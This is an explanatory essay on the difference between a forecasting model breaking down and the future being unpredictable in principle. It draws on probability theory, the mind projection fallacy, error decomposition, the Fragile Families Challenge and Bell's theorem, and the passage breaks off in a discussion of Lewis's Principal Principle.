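# The difference between a model of the future breaking down and the future itself being unpredictable

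## The two claims, and why ignorance belongs to the observer

People often say that nobody can predict what comes after a large technological change, especially the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the name "technological singularity" for that arrival, called the world beyond it unknowable. The remark can mean two things, and people who make it seldom say which they mean.

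The remark that the future is unpredictable past some point can mean two things. Claim A is that our models fail there. People predict the future using growth curves, theories and ordinary expectations about how companies and governments behave, and past some point these tools may stop giving reliable answers. Claim B is that the world itself is unpredictable there, so that no physically possible forecaster working before the event could succeed, whatever theory, evidence and computing power they had.

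Claim B is much stronger than Claim A. Claim A is about the models people have now, which somebody could write out and test, and one good new model would make it false. Claim B is about every possible forecaster, including kinds that nobody has met or built. If B is true, A is true as well, because our own models are among those that must fail. Going from A to B requires an argument, which people often don't give. The step matters because someone who accepts only A has a reason to keep looking for a better model, while accepting B is a reason to stop.

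In this report, a *model* is any set of assumptions from which a forecaster derives what will happen, such as a system of equations or an unwritten hunch that next year will look like this one. A *forecast* is a statement about an outcome the forecaster has not yet seen, and the *phenomenon* is whatever the forecast is about. *Model breakdown* is the failure of a particular model to give reliable forecasts past some point or outside some range. The *observer* is the person, group or machine that holds the evidence and the model.

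Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was good. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, a dry day does not prove her wrong. She is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Under a scoring rule such as the Brier score, her scores also improve when she knows more. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better.

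### Probability as a measure of ignorance

The case for keeping the two claims apart rests on an old idea, that a probability describes an observer's ignorance. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the situation of every being in it, and could do the calculations. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace held that people use the word "chance" for causes they have not traced. In his view, a molecule of air follows its path as surely as a planet does, and the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

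He added that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge, and he showed this with three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. A person who knows only this should give a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from C. If she learns that A holds white balls, the probability rises to one half. If she then learns that B does too, she can be certain that the ball will be black. The contents of C stay the same throughout, and each probability is correct given what she knows at the time.

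Two observers with different information should often give different probabilities, but an observer can still get the wrong number from the information she has. Laplace discussed a mistake the mathematician d'Alembert made in calculating the chance of at least one head in two throws of a coin. D'Alembert counted three cases (a head at once, a tail and then a head, two tails), treated them as equally possible, and got two thirds. But a head on the first throw has a probability of one half and each of the other cases only one quarter, so the answer is three quarters.

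Laplace also gave an example from astronomy. The comet of 1456 terrified Europe. Comets appeared at long intervals and seemed to break the order of nature, so people took this one as a sign of heaven's anger. Edmond Halley later recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed this. Claim A was true of comets in 1456, since nobody had a model that could predict when one would come. But claim B was false of this comet even then, because a forecaster with the theory of gravity and a record of earlier returns could have predicted the next one, though nobody at the time could have known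 that.

### The mind projection fallacy

In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1989) argued that a physical prediction describes the world, while an inference describes only what we know about the world. He called confusing the two the *mind projection fallacy*, after the cinema projector, which makes marks on a strip of film look like real objects moving across a screen. In one form of the fallacy, a person supposes that something she has imagined is a real property of nature. In the other, she supposes that "one's own ignorance signifies some kind of indecision on the part of Nature".

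A year later, in a fuller treatment called *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), Jaynes traced projected imagination back to the gods of the weather and the sea, whom people invented because they felt helpless before forces they did not understand. He wrote projected ignorance as an arrow from "My own ignorance" to "Nature is indeterminate". The terror of 1456 combined elements of both. People could not predict when a comet would come, so they placed it outside the order of nature and then attributed it to an angry heaven.

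Inferring claim B from claim A closely resembles projected ignorance, because it turns "we have no way to work this out" into "there is no way to work this out". The match is not exact because Jaynes was thinking of physics and his word was "indeterminate", whereas something can be fully determinate and still be impossible for anyone to forecast.

His best example of a failure that was fixed is sugar in water. Sugar drifts from where it is more concentrated to where it is less concentrated, but a student who tries to calculate the drift from the motion of one molecule gets zero. The water knocks the molecule left as often as right, so its expected position a short time τ from now is its current position. The equations of motion work equally well backwards, so its expected position a time τ ago seems to be the same, and the estimated velocity is zero.

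The student has left out something she knows, namely that there was more sugar on one side. A molecule that is here now is more likely to have come from the dense side, simply because more molecules started there. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. Write n for the density of the sugar and s² for the average squared distance that a molecule wanders in the time τ. The best estimate of where the molecule came from then shifts towards the dense side by s² times the gradient of log n. Divide by 2τ, the length of the interval from τ ago to τ ahead, and the estimated drift is

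v = −(s²/2τ) · grad(log n).

Multiplying by n gives the flow of sugar, −(s²/2τ) · grad(n). The factor s²/2τ is the diffusion coefficient, which Einstein had derived by a less direct argument. The sugar and the water are the same in both calculations, so the model failed on a tractable phenomenon because of what its user had left out.

Jaynes thought wrong predictions were valuable because people learn from them about factors they had not known about. He compared rejecting a calculation because it gave a wrong answer to disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell is annoying. On this view, the right response when a model breaks down is to look for what is missing.

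Jaynes went further, and seems to overreach. He wrote in the 1990 paper, "No experiment could possibly demonstrate that no cause exists"; in his view, an experimenter can conclude only that she found none. But a theory that has passed many hard tests and leaves no room for a cause is some evidence against the cause, and many physicists think quantum theory is such a theory. Jaynes was still right to ask people who conclude that no cause exists how hard they had looked for one. A long search by well-equipped people that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find, but the lack of a finding is very weak evidence if nobody searched because everyone already believed the search was hopeless.

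*Honesty in Inference*, an essay on Jaynes in American Scientist, suggests why the fallacy is easy to fall into. Hardly anything a gambler would ordinarily learn, such as the phase of the moon, changes the probability he should give to heads. Because the probability stays the same, it seems to be a property of the coin. People may make a similar mistake about the future. If all the forecasters they know of use similar evidence and similar models, the forecasts will all fail at the same point, and the future itself will seem unpredictable beyond it.

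The best-known wording of the principle comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and reasoning, who wrote in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007) that "ignorance exists in the map, not in the territory". The map is a person's picture of the world, and the territory is the world. Yudkowsky added that a person's ignorance about a phenomenon is a fact about that person's state of mind, and that no phenomenon is mysterious in itself. He extended Jaynes's point from "indeterminate" to "beyond understanding", which brings it closer to claim B.

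Yudkowsky's example was vitalism, the theory that living matter moves because of a special vital force, and his main source was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Kelvin had written that the influence of life on matter is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky took this to mean that the secret of life was infinitely beyond the reach of science. A reader objected in the comments that the words "hitherto entered on" limit the remark to inquiries made so far. On that reading, Kelvin was making claim A, and Yudkowsky had answered it as though it were B. Another reader replied that Kelvin's next sentence calls the effects of life "infinitely different from any possible result of the fortuitous concourse of atoms", which covers all mechanical explanations, including untried ones. Both readers have a point, because Kelvin moves from something like A to something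 like B without giving an argument for the step.

Yudkowsky's other complaint was that the vital force explained every outcome equally well. Someone who believed in it could not say in advance whether a hand would give off heat or absorb it. Commenters thought this unfair to the historical vitalists, who did rule some things out. They held that plain chemistry could not make the products of life, so Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a component of urine, counted against them. The commenters are right about the history, but the complaint still applies to "unpredictable" when someone uses it to describe what a thing is like, because the word fits any outcome.

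In *Mind Projection Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky extended the idea beyond probability. Old science fiction magazines had covers showing an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. He suggested that the artist had treated her attractiveness as a property she has, like her height, and so never asked whether a creature with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive. It is easy to make the same mistake with "unpredictable". The word is used in sentences like "heavy", but its meaning is closer to "far away", which depends on where the observer is.

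### A coin under a hand

Suppose a coin has landed and someone has covered it with a hand. Ann has not looked, so she gives heads a 50% probability. Ben caught a glimpse as the hand came down and thinks he saw a head. He knows from experience that such glimpses are right 19 times in 20, so he gives heads 95%. They disagree, but both may be reasonable because each has the right number for the evidence they hold. If Ben reports his glimpse and Ann trusts his eyesight, she should move to 95% as well, even though the coin has not changed.

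Suppose Ann and Ben do this with a thousand coins. Ann always says 50% and is right about half the time. Ben says 95% for whichever face he thinks he saw and is right about 95% of the time. Both are well calibrated, but Ann's average Brier score is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.0475, and the gap measures how much more Ben knows. Now add Carl, who never looks but still says 95% for one face or the other. He is right half the time and scores 0.4525, much worse than Ann. Her 50% is the best anyone can do with her evidence, but she would be wrong to say that nobody could do better on these coins, because Ben does.

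Yudkowsky's sequel, *Probability is in the Mind*, has a harder version. Someone tells you that a coin is biased, but not which way or by how much, then tosses it and covers it. People who define probability as a long-run frequency refuse to say 50%, because one half is the only frequency the coin cannot have. Yudkowsky says 50%, because the number describes his information, which does not favour either side.

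Some philosophers reject the claim that probabilities are only in the mind. They hold that chance is a physical property, a propensity of a system to produce certain outcomes, and it does seem that a person can be wrong about the chances of a fair die. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) defends the view that chances, too, belong to our description of the world. Even if we can treat chance this way, something in the world may still correspond to it. But the dispute makes no difference to Ann and Ben, because the coin has already landed. Any propensity it had has already produced its outcome, so even someone who believes in propensities should agree that Ann's 50% now describes her own uncertainty.

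The landed coin is in one respect an easier case than a forecast of the next century, because its outcome is already settled. Yudkowsky comes closer to the harder case with a machine that throws coins and a robot that predicts each throw before it happens. People who test the machine find heads half the time. The robot, which has sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics, watches the machine prepare and predicts the throws with 90% accuracy. It can do this because the machine's present state contains most of the information it needs. Whether the present always contains enough information, for every kind of outcome and however far ahead, is a question about the world, which defining "probability" more carefully cannot answer.

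### Ignorance that nobody can cure

Ignorance can belong to the observer even if the observer can never get rid of it. On the page where Laplace imagined his perfect intelligence, he wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, holds that a meaningful question has an answer, and that people who cannot settle the question are ignorant of the answer. This does not imply that they could find it. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Ignorance, Error, and Mystery*, thinks that some answers are permanently out of reach. He says that things have explanations, but perhaps not ones we could ever know, and gives the example of crimes that only the criminal can explain.

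A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2017) gives the example of squirrels, which do not know that there is an economic crisis in Greece and never will. The crisis is not mysterious in itself. The ignorance is entirely the squirrels', yet they can do nothing about it. The post concludes that we should expect to be in the same position towards some facts. Even if that is right, it falls short of claim B, because facts that people can never know might still be knowable to other observers, just as an economist can understand the Greek crisis.

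Jaynes pointed out that one could write a hundred different computer programs that each fix the time of the next event by some complicated rule, and all produce data that look random. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more data, but someone who could read the program would find it easily. Jaynes rightly concluded that the experimenter must not infer from her failure that there is no rule.

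A cleverer observer has less to gain against the cipher known as the one-time pad. The sender combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a secret key as long as the message, and never uses the key again. To someone without the key, every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, so neither a faster computer nor a better theory of codes helps. The sender knows the message word for word, so the ignorance belongs to the eavesdropper, as Yudkowsky's maxim requires. Yet there is a mathematical proof that no eavesdropper can do better with the same evidence.

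A defender of claim B can therefore agree with Laplace, Jaynes and Yudkowsky that ignorance belongs to the observer, and still hold that in this case no forecaster could remove it before the event. Claim A does not establish that conclusion, however many models have failed. She needs an argument like the proof about the cipher, which shows why every possible forecaster must lack what the forecast requires. To refute her, an opponent has to produce a forecaster who succeeds or show that one is possible, not just repeat that ignorance belongs to the observer.

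## Unpredictable for whom, and by what means

People use the word "unpredictable" for many claims that are stronger than saying one model failed but weaker than saying every possible forecaster would fail. The word leaves out who can't make the prediction, as an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher shows. A woman says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before or after the tea. The experimenter gives her eight cups, four of each kind, in an order he has shuffled. The philosopher Antony Eagle (2005) pointed out in *Randomness is Unpredictability* that the order has to be random for her but not for him. If she could predict it, her answers would show nothing about her palate, but he has to know it to mark them.

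We can't judge the claim "the order of the cups is unpredictable" until we know who is forecasting and what evidence she has. For most forecasts, we also need to know her means of calculation and her theory. Two people may have the same weather measurements and equations, but one who has only a pencil will finish the calculation too late to forecast the storm. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume, so someone who uses it can predict the pressure after heating but not the position of a particular molecule.

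Anyone who calls something unpredictable also has to state what is being predicted and how precisely. A biologist may have no idea which two fish will mate and still predict accurately how often fish with the same gene will pair up. Forecasting the noon temperature to within ten degrees can be easy months ahead, while forecasting it to within half a degree may be hard even a day ahead. A complete claim is therefore rather long, but people can check it. An example is "With these measurements, these equations and an hour on this computer, nobody can forecast the noon temperature on 1 March to within one degree."

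### Eagle's definition

Eagle built most of these details into a definition. His *prediction function* takes the present state of a system, as far as the forecaster can discern it, and gives a probability for each state the system might be in after a certain time. The functions available to her depend on the theory she accepts, how finely she can observe and how much she can calculate. An event is *unpredictable* for her if the best available function, applied to her evidence, gives it a probability other than 1. It is *random* for her if her evidence about the system's present state doesn't change the probability that the theory alone gives it.

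Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a resident knows that a wet day follows a wet day 60% of the time. Today is wet. Tomorrow's rain is unpredictable for her in Eagle's sense, because 60% is less than certain, but it is not random, because today's weather has doubled the probability. If each day's weather depends only on the day before, the probability she can give falls to 43% for the day after tomorrow and to 30.2% for a week from today. By then rain is practically random for her, though it may be far from random for a meteorologist with satellite pictures.

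Eagle admits that his term "unpredictable" is broad, since it includes events that a forecaster expects with 99% confidence. But when people say that some future is beyond prediction, they presumably mean more than that nobody can be certain about it. They seem to mean something closer to what he calls "random", where nothing anyone now knows should change the probabilities. That claim is so strong that one informative fact would refute it.

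Eagle objects to equating randomness with indeterminism, the absence of laws that fix what happens next, as many philosophers had done. He points out that biologists treat mating as random, and statisticians coin tosses, without taking any view about fundamental physics. In his account, a mind like the one Laplace imagined might find nothing random, while almost everything is random for a fungus. He denies that this makes randomness a matter of opinion, because a given theory, precision of observation and computing power determine whether a process is predictable.

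Another philosopher, Timothy Williamson, pointed out to Eagle that a weak chess player cannot anticipate the moves of a much stronger opponent, so Eagle's definition seems to make those moves random. Eagle replied that the relevant forecaster is a whole community, which includes the opponent, who can predict his own play. This reply seems weak, because the opponent knows his moves by choosing them, not by forecasting them. Eagle's better reply was that the weak player can go over the game afterwards, work out the strategy and do better next time, which nobody can do with a list of coin tosses.

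That reply depends on Eagle's judging randomness by the best theory that suits a community's abilities, whether or not the community has found it. He says that "contingencies of ignorance" should not make an event random. On this view the comet of 1456 was not random even for the people it terrified, provided that the theory of gravity was within their abilities, which is hard to decide. They had no telescopes and no calculus, but their descendants acquired both. If a community's abilities include whatever it could develop, very little is random for it, and if they include only what it has today, the definition comes close to describing present ignorance.

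### Five strengths of the claim

If someone calls an event unpredictable, she could be making any of the following claims, which run from weak to strong.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody predicted it | The result of a village election that nobody tried to forecast | A dated forecast that was right |
| This model cannot predict it | The path of one molecule, using thermodynamics alone | Good forecasts from the same model |
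| No model now known can predict it | The return of a comet, in 1456 | Good forecasts from a model that already exists |
| No human institution could predict it | The hour of an earthquake, if a forecast would take measurements throughout the Earth's crust | A forecasting programme that people could carry out in time |
| No physically possible forecaster could predict it | The moment when a single radioactive atom decays, on the usual reading of quantum theory | Any possible forecaster who would succeed before the event |

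Claim A covers the rows about this model and about all models now known, and claim B is the last row. Lucky guesses aside, the claim in each row implies the claims in all the rows above it, except that neither of the top two implies the other. If nobody uses a good model, an event it could have predicted may go unpredicted. Somebody may also predict, by other means, an event that a bad model fails to predict.

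Two of the steps down the table are much larger than they look. A speaker who moves from "no model now known" to "no human institution" has to rule out every model that people could build but have not yet built. Moving from there to "no physically possible forecaster" also requires ruling out forecasters with more time, better instruments and perhaps better minds than any human institution has.

Claim B is not always the one that matters in practice. A government deciding whether to pay for earthquake forecasts needs to know what an institution could do within its budget and deadline. A forecaster that is possible in principle but that nobody can build is of no use to it. If no institution can do the job, the government should say that none can at present, since that may change.

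### Splitting the error

Statisticians have a way of dividing the blame for a bad forecast between the model and its inputs. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome, f(X) for the forecast and m(X) for the true average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, state the rule for the expected squared error, with E for an average over cases:

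E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²].

The term E[(Y − m(X))²] is the *irreducible error*, which measures how much outcomes vary among cases that look identical to the forecaster. The term E[(f(X) − m(X))²] is the *learnable error*, which measures how far her forecasts are from the true averages. A better model with the same inputs would remove it. Lundberg and colleagues call it learning error.

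The rule follows from writing the forecast error as (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − f(X)). Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Among cases with the same inputs, m(X) − f(X) is constant, and Y − m(X) averages zero because m(X) is the average of Y. So the product averages zero, leaving only the two squares.

Suppose Dana forecasts how many minutes late a bus will be, knowing only the hour of the day. Her average squared error is 9. Delays within the same hour have a variance of 4, so even a forecaster who knew the true average delay for every hour would have an average squared error of 4. The other 5 comes from Dana's mistakes about those averages, and a better model could remove it without any new information.

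Now the bus company publishes its rota, which shows which of two drivers is on duty. They share every hour equally. One runs a minute later than the average for the hour and the other a minute earlier, which accounts for a variance of 1. For anyone who uses the rota, the irreducible error is therefore 3. If Dana keeps using her old model, her error is still 9, but 6 of that is now learnable. The buses haven't changed, but a quarter of the error previously counted as irreducible is now learnable.

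"Irreducible" error is thus error that can't be reduced with the given inputs. Lundberg and colleagues say explicitly that the only way to lower it is to change the task, for instance by adding an input. People who forget this can easily mistake a large irreducible error for evidence of claim B.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

Dana can tell from her total error of 9 only that the irreducible error is at most 9. If a rival using the same inputs gets down to 6, the irreducible error is at most 6. No number of failed attempts to get lower would show that it is above zero.

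One forecaster who reliably does better than the baseline therefore refutes the claim that nobody can, while a forecaster who fails shows only that her own theory, evidence and computing power were not enough. Eagle counts better-than-chance prediction of a process as strong evidence that the process is not random. He also notes that a finite run of data can never establish randomness in the strict mathematical sense he discusses, because for any finite run there is some rule that could have produced it.

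A successful forecast is evidence of predictability only if it was more than luck. If 1,000 people guess the winners of ten evenly matched games, about one of them will get all ten right. A forecaster's success is convincing if she recorded many forecasts in advance and the judges did not choose her afterwards for having been right. Even then, it is evidence only about the question she answered. Halley's success showed that one comet's return was predictable to within a few months, but it didn't show whether the returns of other comets were.

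One way to estimate irreducible error directly is to compare repeated cases with identical inputs. If Dana records 200 buses at eight o'clock, she can measure how much they differ, and no model that uses only the hour can have an error smaller than that spread. The method works badly when there are many inputs, because no two cases are alike, and it doesn't work at all for an event that happens once. Even where it works, the limit applies only to forecasters who have just those inputs.

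### When the process itself changes

A forecaster's good record shows that she could predict a process as it worked at the time. In *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, the economists Hendry and Mizon (2014) distinguished three ways outcomes can be unpredictable, and treated a change in the process as the most troublesome for forecasting. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute, explains the three with dice.

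Someone who rolls fair dice can expect three sixes in a row once in 216 tries, but she can't predict which ones. This is *intrinsic unpredictability*, which Hendry and Mizon define as when the available information doesn't change a variable's probabilities. Their definition is very nearly Eagle's definition of randomness. Ten sixes in a row should come up about once in 60 million tries, so if enough people play, it will happen to someone. This is *instance unpredictability*, where nobody can predict when a rare and extreme result will occur, even if everyone knows the probabilities. Now suppose a cheat switches on a hidden magnet that favours sixes during his own turns. His opponent's probabilities are then wrong because the process has changed. This is *extrinsic unpredictability*, which comes from a shift the forecaster did not foresee.

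A run of surprises can help a forecaster tell a shift in the average from a rare result. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an outcome lies at least s standard deviations from its average is at most 1/s², for any distribution with a finite variance. A surprise of at least ten standard deviations therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 100, and two in a row, if they are independent, at most 1 in 10,000. When several extreme results arrive together, it is usually more sensible to suspect that the average has moved than to attribute them to chance.

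A shift in the process can make even good forecasts much worse. Suppose Dana has learned the true average for every hour, so that her average squared error is down to 4. Then the council installs a traffic light that adds three minutes to each bus journey. Her forecasts are now three minutes too low on average, and her average squared error jumps to 4 + 9 = 13. Hendry and Mizon prove that a forecaster who lacks some relevant information, such as the rota, makes larger errors, but that these errors are not systematically in one direction as long as the process stays the same. When the process shifts, she should expect errors in one direction.

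She could learn the additional 9 from a week of late buses. Hendry and Mizon also hold that economists can often model a shift after it has happened, even when they could not forecast it. A shift need not surprise everyone. The council's engineer knew the date when the light would go on, just as the cheat knew about his magnet. Hendry and Mizon allow that further information might help to predict some shifts, and they think that few economic variables are intrinsically unpredictable for someone with all the information there is. So claim B can be false even when extrinsic unpredictability ruins every forecast in use.

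Their historical examples support the same conclusion. The average age at death rose from around 40 to around 80 over the centuries they consider, so anyone who had assumed a fixed average would have been badly wrong. Yet in the richer countries the yearly gain has been very steady since about 1860, at "a weekend a week", apart from the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. A gain of two days in every seven adds up to 40 years over 140 years. A forecaster in 1860 who projected the gain instead of the level would have done very well, but she could not have known that the gain would hold. It is much easier to identify the stable quantity afterwards.

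### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers who assess the safety of buildings and machines classify uncertainty as *aleatory* or *epistemic*. Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for a die, is supposed to be variation in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. Engineers disagree about whether these are different things or just labels that a modeller chooses between.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) explain that a modeller calls an uncertainty epistemic if she sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she does not. By this test, the difference between the two bus drivers was aleatory for Dana until the company published the rota, and epistemic afterwards.

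Other engineers want a sharper distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging consensus that ordinary probability theory suits the aleatory kind, while the epistemic kind may need a different mathematical method. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) still treat them as two types that often occur together and interact, and consider it critical to model both accurately.

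The difference matters in practice. Imagine 100 bolts, each with a 1% chance of failing. If their strengths vary independently, about one bolt will fail, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. But if all the bolts come from one batch, and the 1% is the chance that the whole batch is bad, there is a 1% chance that every bolt fails. An engineer who writes down only "1% per bolt" leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the failures are linked. She can record that using ordinary probability theory, without believing in two kinds of uncertainty.

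A report from PNNL, a United States national laboratory, considers the suggestion that the label is unimportant if it makes no difference to any decision. The report tests this by sorting the uncertainties in a safety study in different ways and checking whether the conclusions change. This is sensible for a safety study, but the choice of meaning matters a great deal in an argument about whether the future is predictable in principle. If "aleatory" means only that the modeller sees no way to reduce the uncertainty, calling the future aleatory does not support claim B.

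### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have tried to measure how much of a person's life other people can predict. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Its researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, visited their homes and tested the children's abilities. Salganik and colleagues gave teams of outside researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine.

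The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and could use any method to predict the rest. The organisers based the final scores on families whose outcomes no team had seen. They received valid entries from 160 teams.

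The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from always predicting the average),

where the average came from the families whose outcomes the teams could see. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than giving every family the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, put the best score for grades at 0.19, which means that the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average.

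The low scores for rare events are harder to interpret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns against comparing these scores across outcomes, because only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff. If 6% of families are evicted, predicting a 6% chance for every family gives a Brier score of about 0.056, and a model with an R² of 0.05 improves this to about 0.054.

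Salganik and colleagues compared the teams' predictions with those of a simple model that used four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and the teams tended to fail on the same families.

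The result is some evidence that the teams had got everything out of the data, and that the remaining error came from unpredictability in the lives themselves. It is much better evidence than one team's result would be, because 160 teams tried different methods. But they all learned from the same small set of families, so they may all have missed the same patterns. The sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which.

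Lundberg and colleagues asked her question about school grades and found reasons to blame both the models and the inputs. The teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. If each of the 12,942 variables had just two values, there would be 2 to the power 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed each to have an effect alone and in pairs, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Learnable error could therefore be large even though nobody managed to remove it. The irreducible error also couldn't be measured from the spread in grades among identical families, because with so many variables practically no two families are identical.

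To learn about the inputs, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.04 for Lola, on a scale from 1 to 4, and she got 3.75. Her mother had been involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents gave her a home and an address near a better school. The survey had not recorded this support. Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 and got 1.25. At nine she had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it grouped her with children whose troubles were probably much milder than hers.

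These stories are open to hindsight bias. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades, but the family did, and people can usually find a reason for something that has already happened. Forty interviews also cannot show how much of the total error each cause explains. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better.

The usual remedy, "more data", is ambiguous because it can mean more families or more variables. More families would reduce the learnable error but not the irreducible error. More variables would reduce the irreducible error, but the learnable error might grow because there would be more to learn from the same number of children. A different kind of input may sometimes help more than additional survey answers. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports successful predictions from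 essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958, but it studied a different group and different outcomes, so it does not show that essays would have made predictions in the Challenge successful.

The Challenge supports the claim that no model known to the teams could predict these outcomes well from these variables and this many families. It provides little evidence about human institutions in general, which could ask Lola about her neighbours or give Hennessey a finer scale. It also leaves open other questions about the same children, since researchers can estimate a group's average accurately even when its members vary widely.

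A better questionnaire would have helped less with Bella, whose average was predicted to be 3.06 but was actually 1.50. After the last input data were collected, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A forecaster who met her at 14 would have known all this. Whether anyone could have foreseen it when she was nine depends on how her father died and whether the causes were already detectable.

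## Chance and chaos as limits on prediction

A doctor who examined Bella's father when she was nine might have foreseen his death, but examining a radioactive atom doesn't seem to help predict when it will decay. Iodine-131, which hospitals use to treat the thyroid, has a half-life of about eight days. An atom of it has a 50% chance of decaying in the next eight days and about an 8% chance of decaying in the next day, however long ago it formed. Nobody has found anything about a particular atom that would allow a better prediction.

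Many physicists think no hidden cause determines when an atom decays. In standard quantum theory, a complete description of the atom gives only a probability of decay, so one of two identical atoms can decay today and the other next month. Jaynes would have replied that failing to find a cause does not show that there is none. But in 1964 the physicist John Bell worked out how an experiment could rule out a class of hidden causes.

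### What Bell's theorem rules out

A source sends out pairs of photons, or particles of light, one to each of two distant detectors. Each detector has a polarising filter, which the experimenters can set at 0°, 60° or 120°, and each photon either passes its filter or doesn't. Whenever both filters have the same setting, the two photons do the same thing. The obvious explanation is that they left the source with matching outcomes already fixed for all three settings, such as "pass, pass, stop".

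Experimenters can test this explanation. With three settings and two possible results, at least two of a photon's preset results must be the same. If the experimenters choose two different settings at random, photons with the preset results "pass, pass, stop" will match for one of the three possible pairs of settings, and photons with three identical results will match for all of them. The photons should therefore match at least a third of the time, whatever the mixture of preset results. Quantum theory predicts that they will match only a quarter of the time (cos² 60°). Experiments of this kind, including three in 2015 that closed the main loopholes in earlier tests, have agreed with quantum theory.

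The photons' results were therefore not fixed in advance, provided that the setting of one filter doesn't affect the photon at the other, that the experimenters' choices of setting are independent of whatever might have fixed the results, and that each measurement has a single result. Bell's theorem doesn't rule out hidden causes that act instantly over a distance.

In 2012, the physicists Eric Cavalcanti and Howard Wiseman concluded that nobody can list in advance what both photons would do for every combination of settings if no signal can travel faster than light, as physicists have strong reasons to believe. Because the photons agree less than a third of the time, the list would in some cases have to make one photon's result depend on the setting of the other filter. A person at one detector who had the list could then look at his own result and learn something about the distant setting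 at once, which would amount to a faster-than-light signal. A defender of claim B needs this kind of proof, though this one covers only these photons and not every uncertain event.

### Putting the uncertainty back in the observer

In the theory that David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The theory is consistent with Bell's theorem because it allows a measurement in one place to instantly affect a particle elsewhere. The exact positions of an atom's particles determine when it will decay, so a physicist gives a 50% chance of decay only because she doesn't know those positions. But if the particles have the statistical spread that the theory assumes, nobody can learn their positions well enough to improve on the quantum probabilities.

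Hugh Everett's 1957 approach, now called the many-worlds interpretation, removes chance in another way. The atom decays within eight days in some branches of the world and survives in others, and each branch contains a version of the physicist. Under the theory, all of this is determined in advance. Before she looks at her detector, she may not know which branch she is in, but that is uncertainty about her own location. A forecaster could describe every branch correctly and still be unable to say which result "she" will see, because a version of her will see each one.

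These theories differ on whether chance exists in the world, but under all of them, a forecaster can give the physicist no better figure than 50%. Claim B about the decay therefore doesn't depend on which theory is right.

### What objective chance would do to the maxim

If some chances are objective, the maxim that ignorance exists only in the map needs a qualification. The philosopher David Lewis stated how belief should follow chance in 1980, in what he called the *Principal Principle*. Write C for the degree of belief of a reasonable person, A for an event, and E for her other evidence. Then

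C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

The evidence must be what Lewis called admissible, which roughly means that it bears on whether the event happens only by bearing on the event's chance. Records of the past are normally admissible, while a report from a reliable crystal ball is not.

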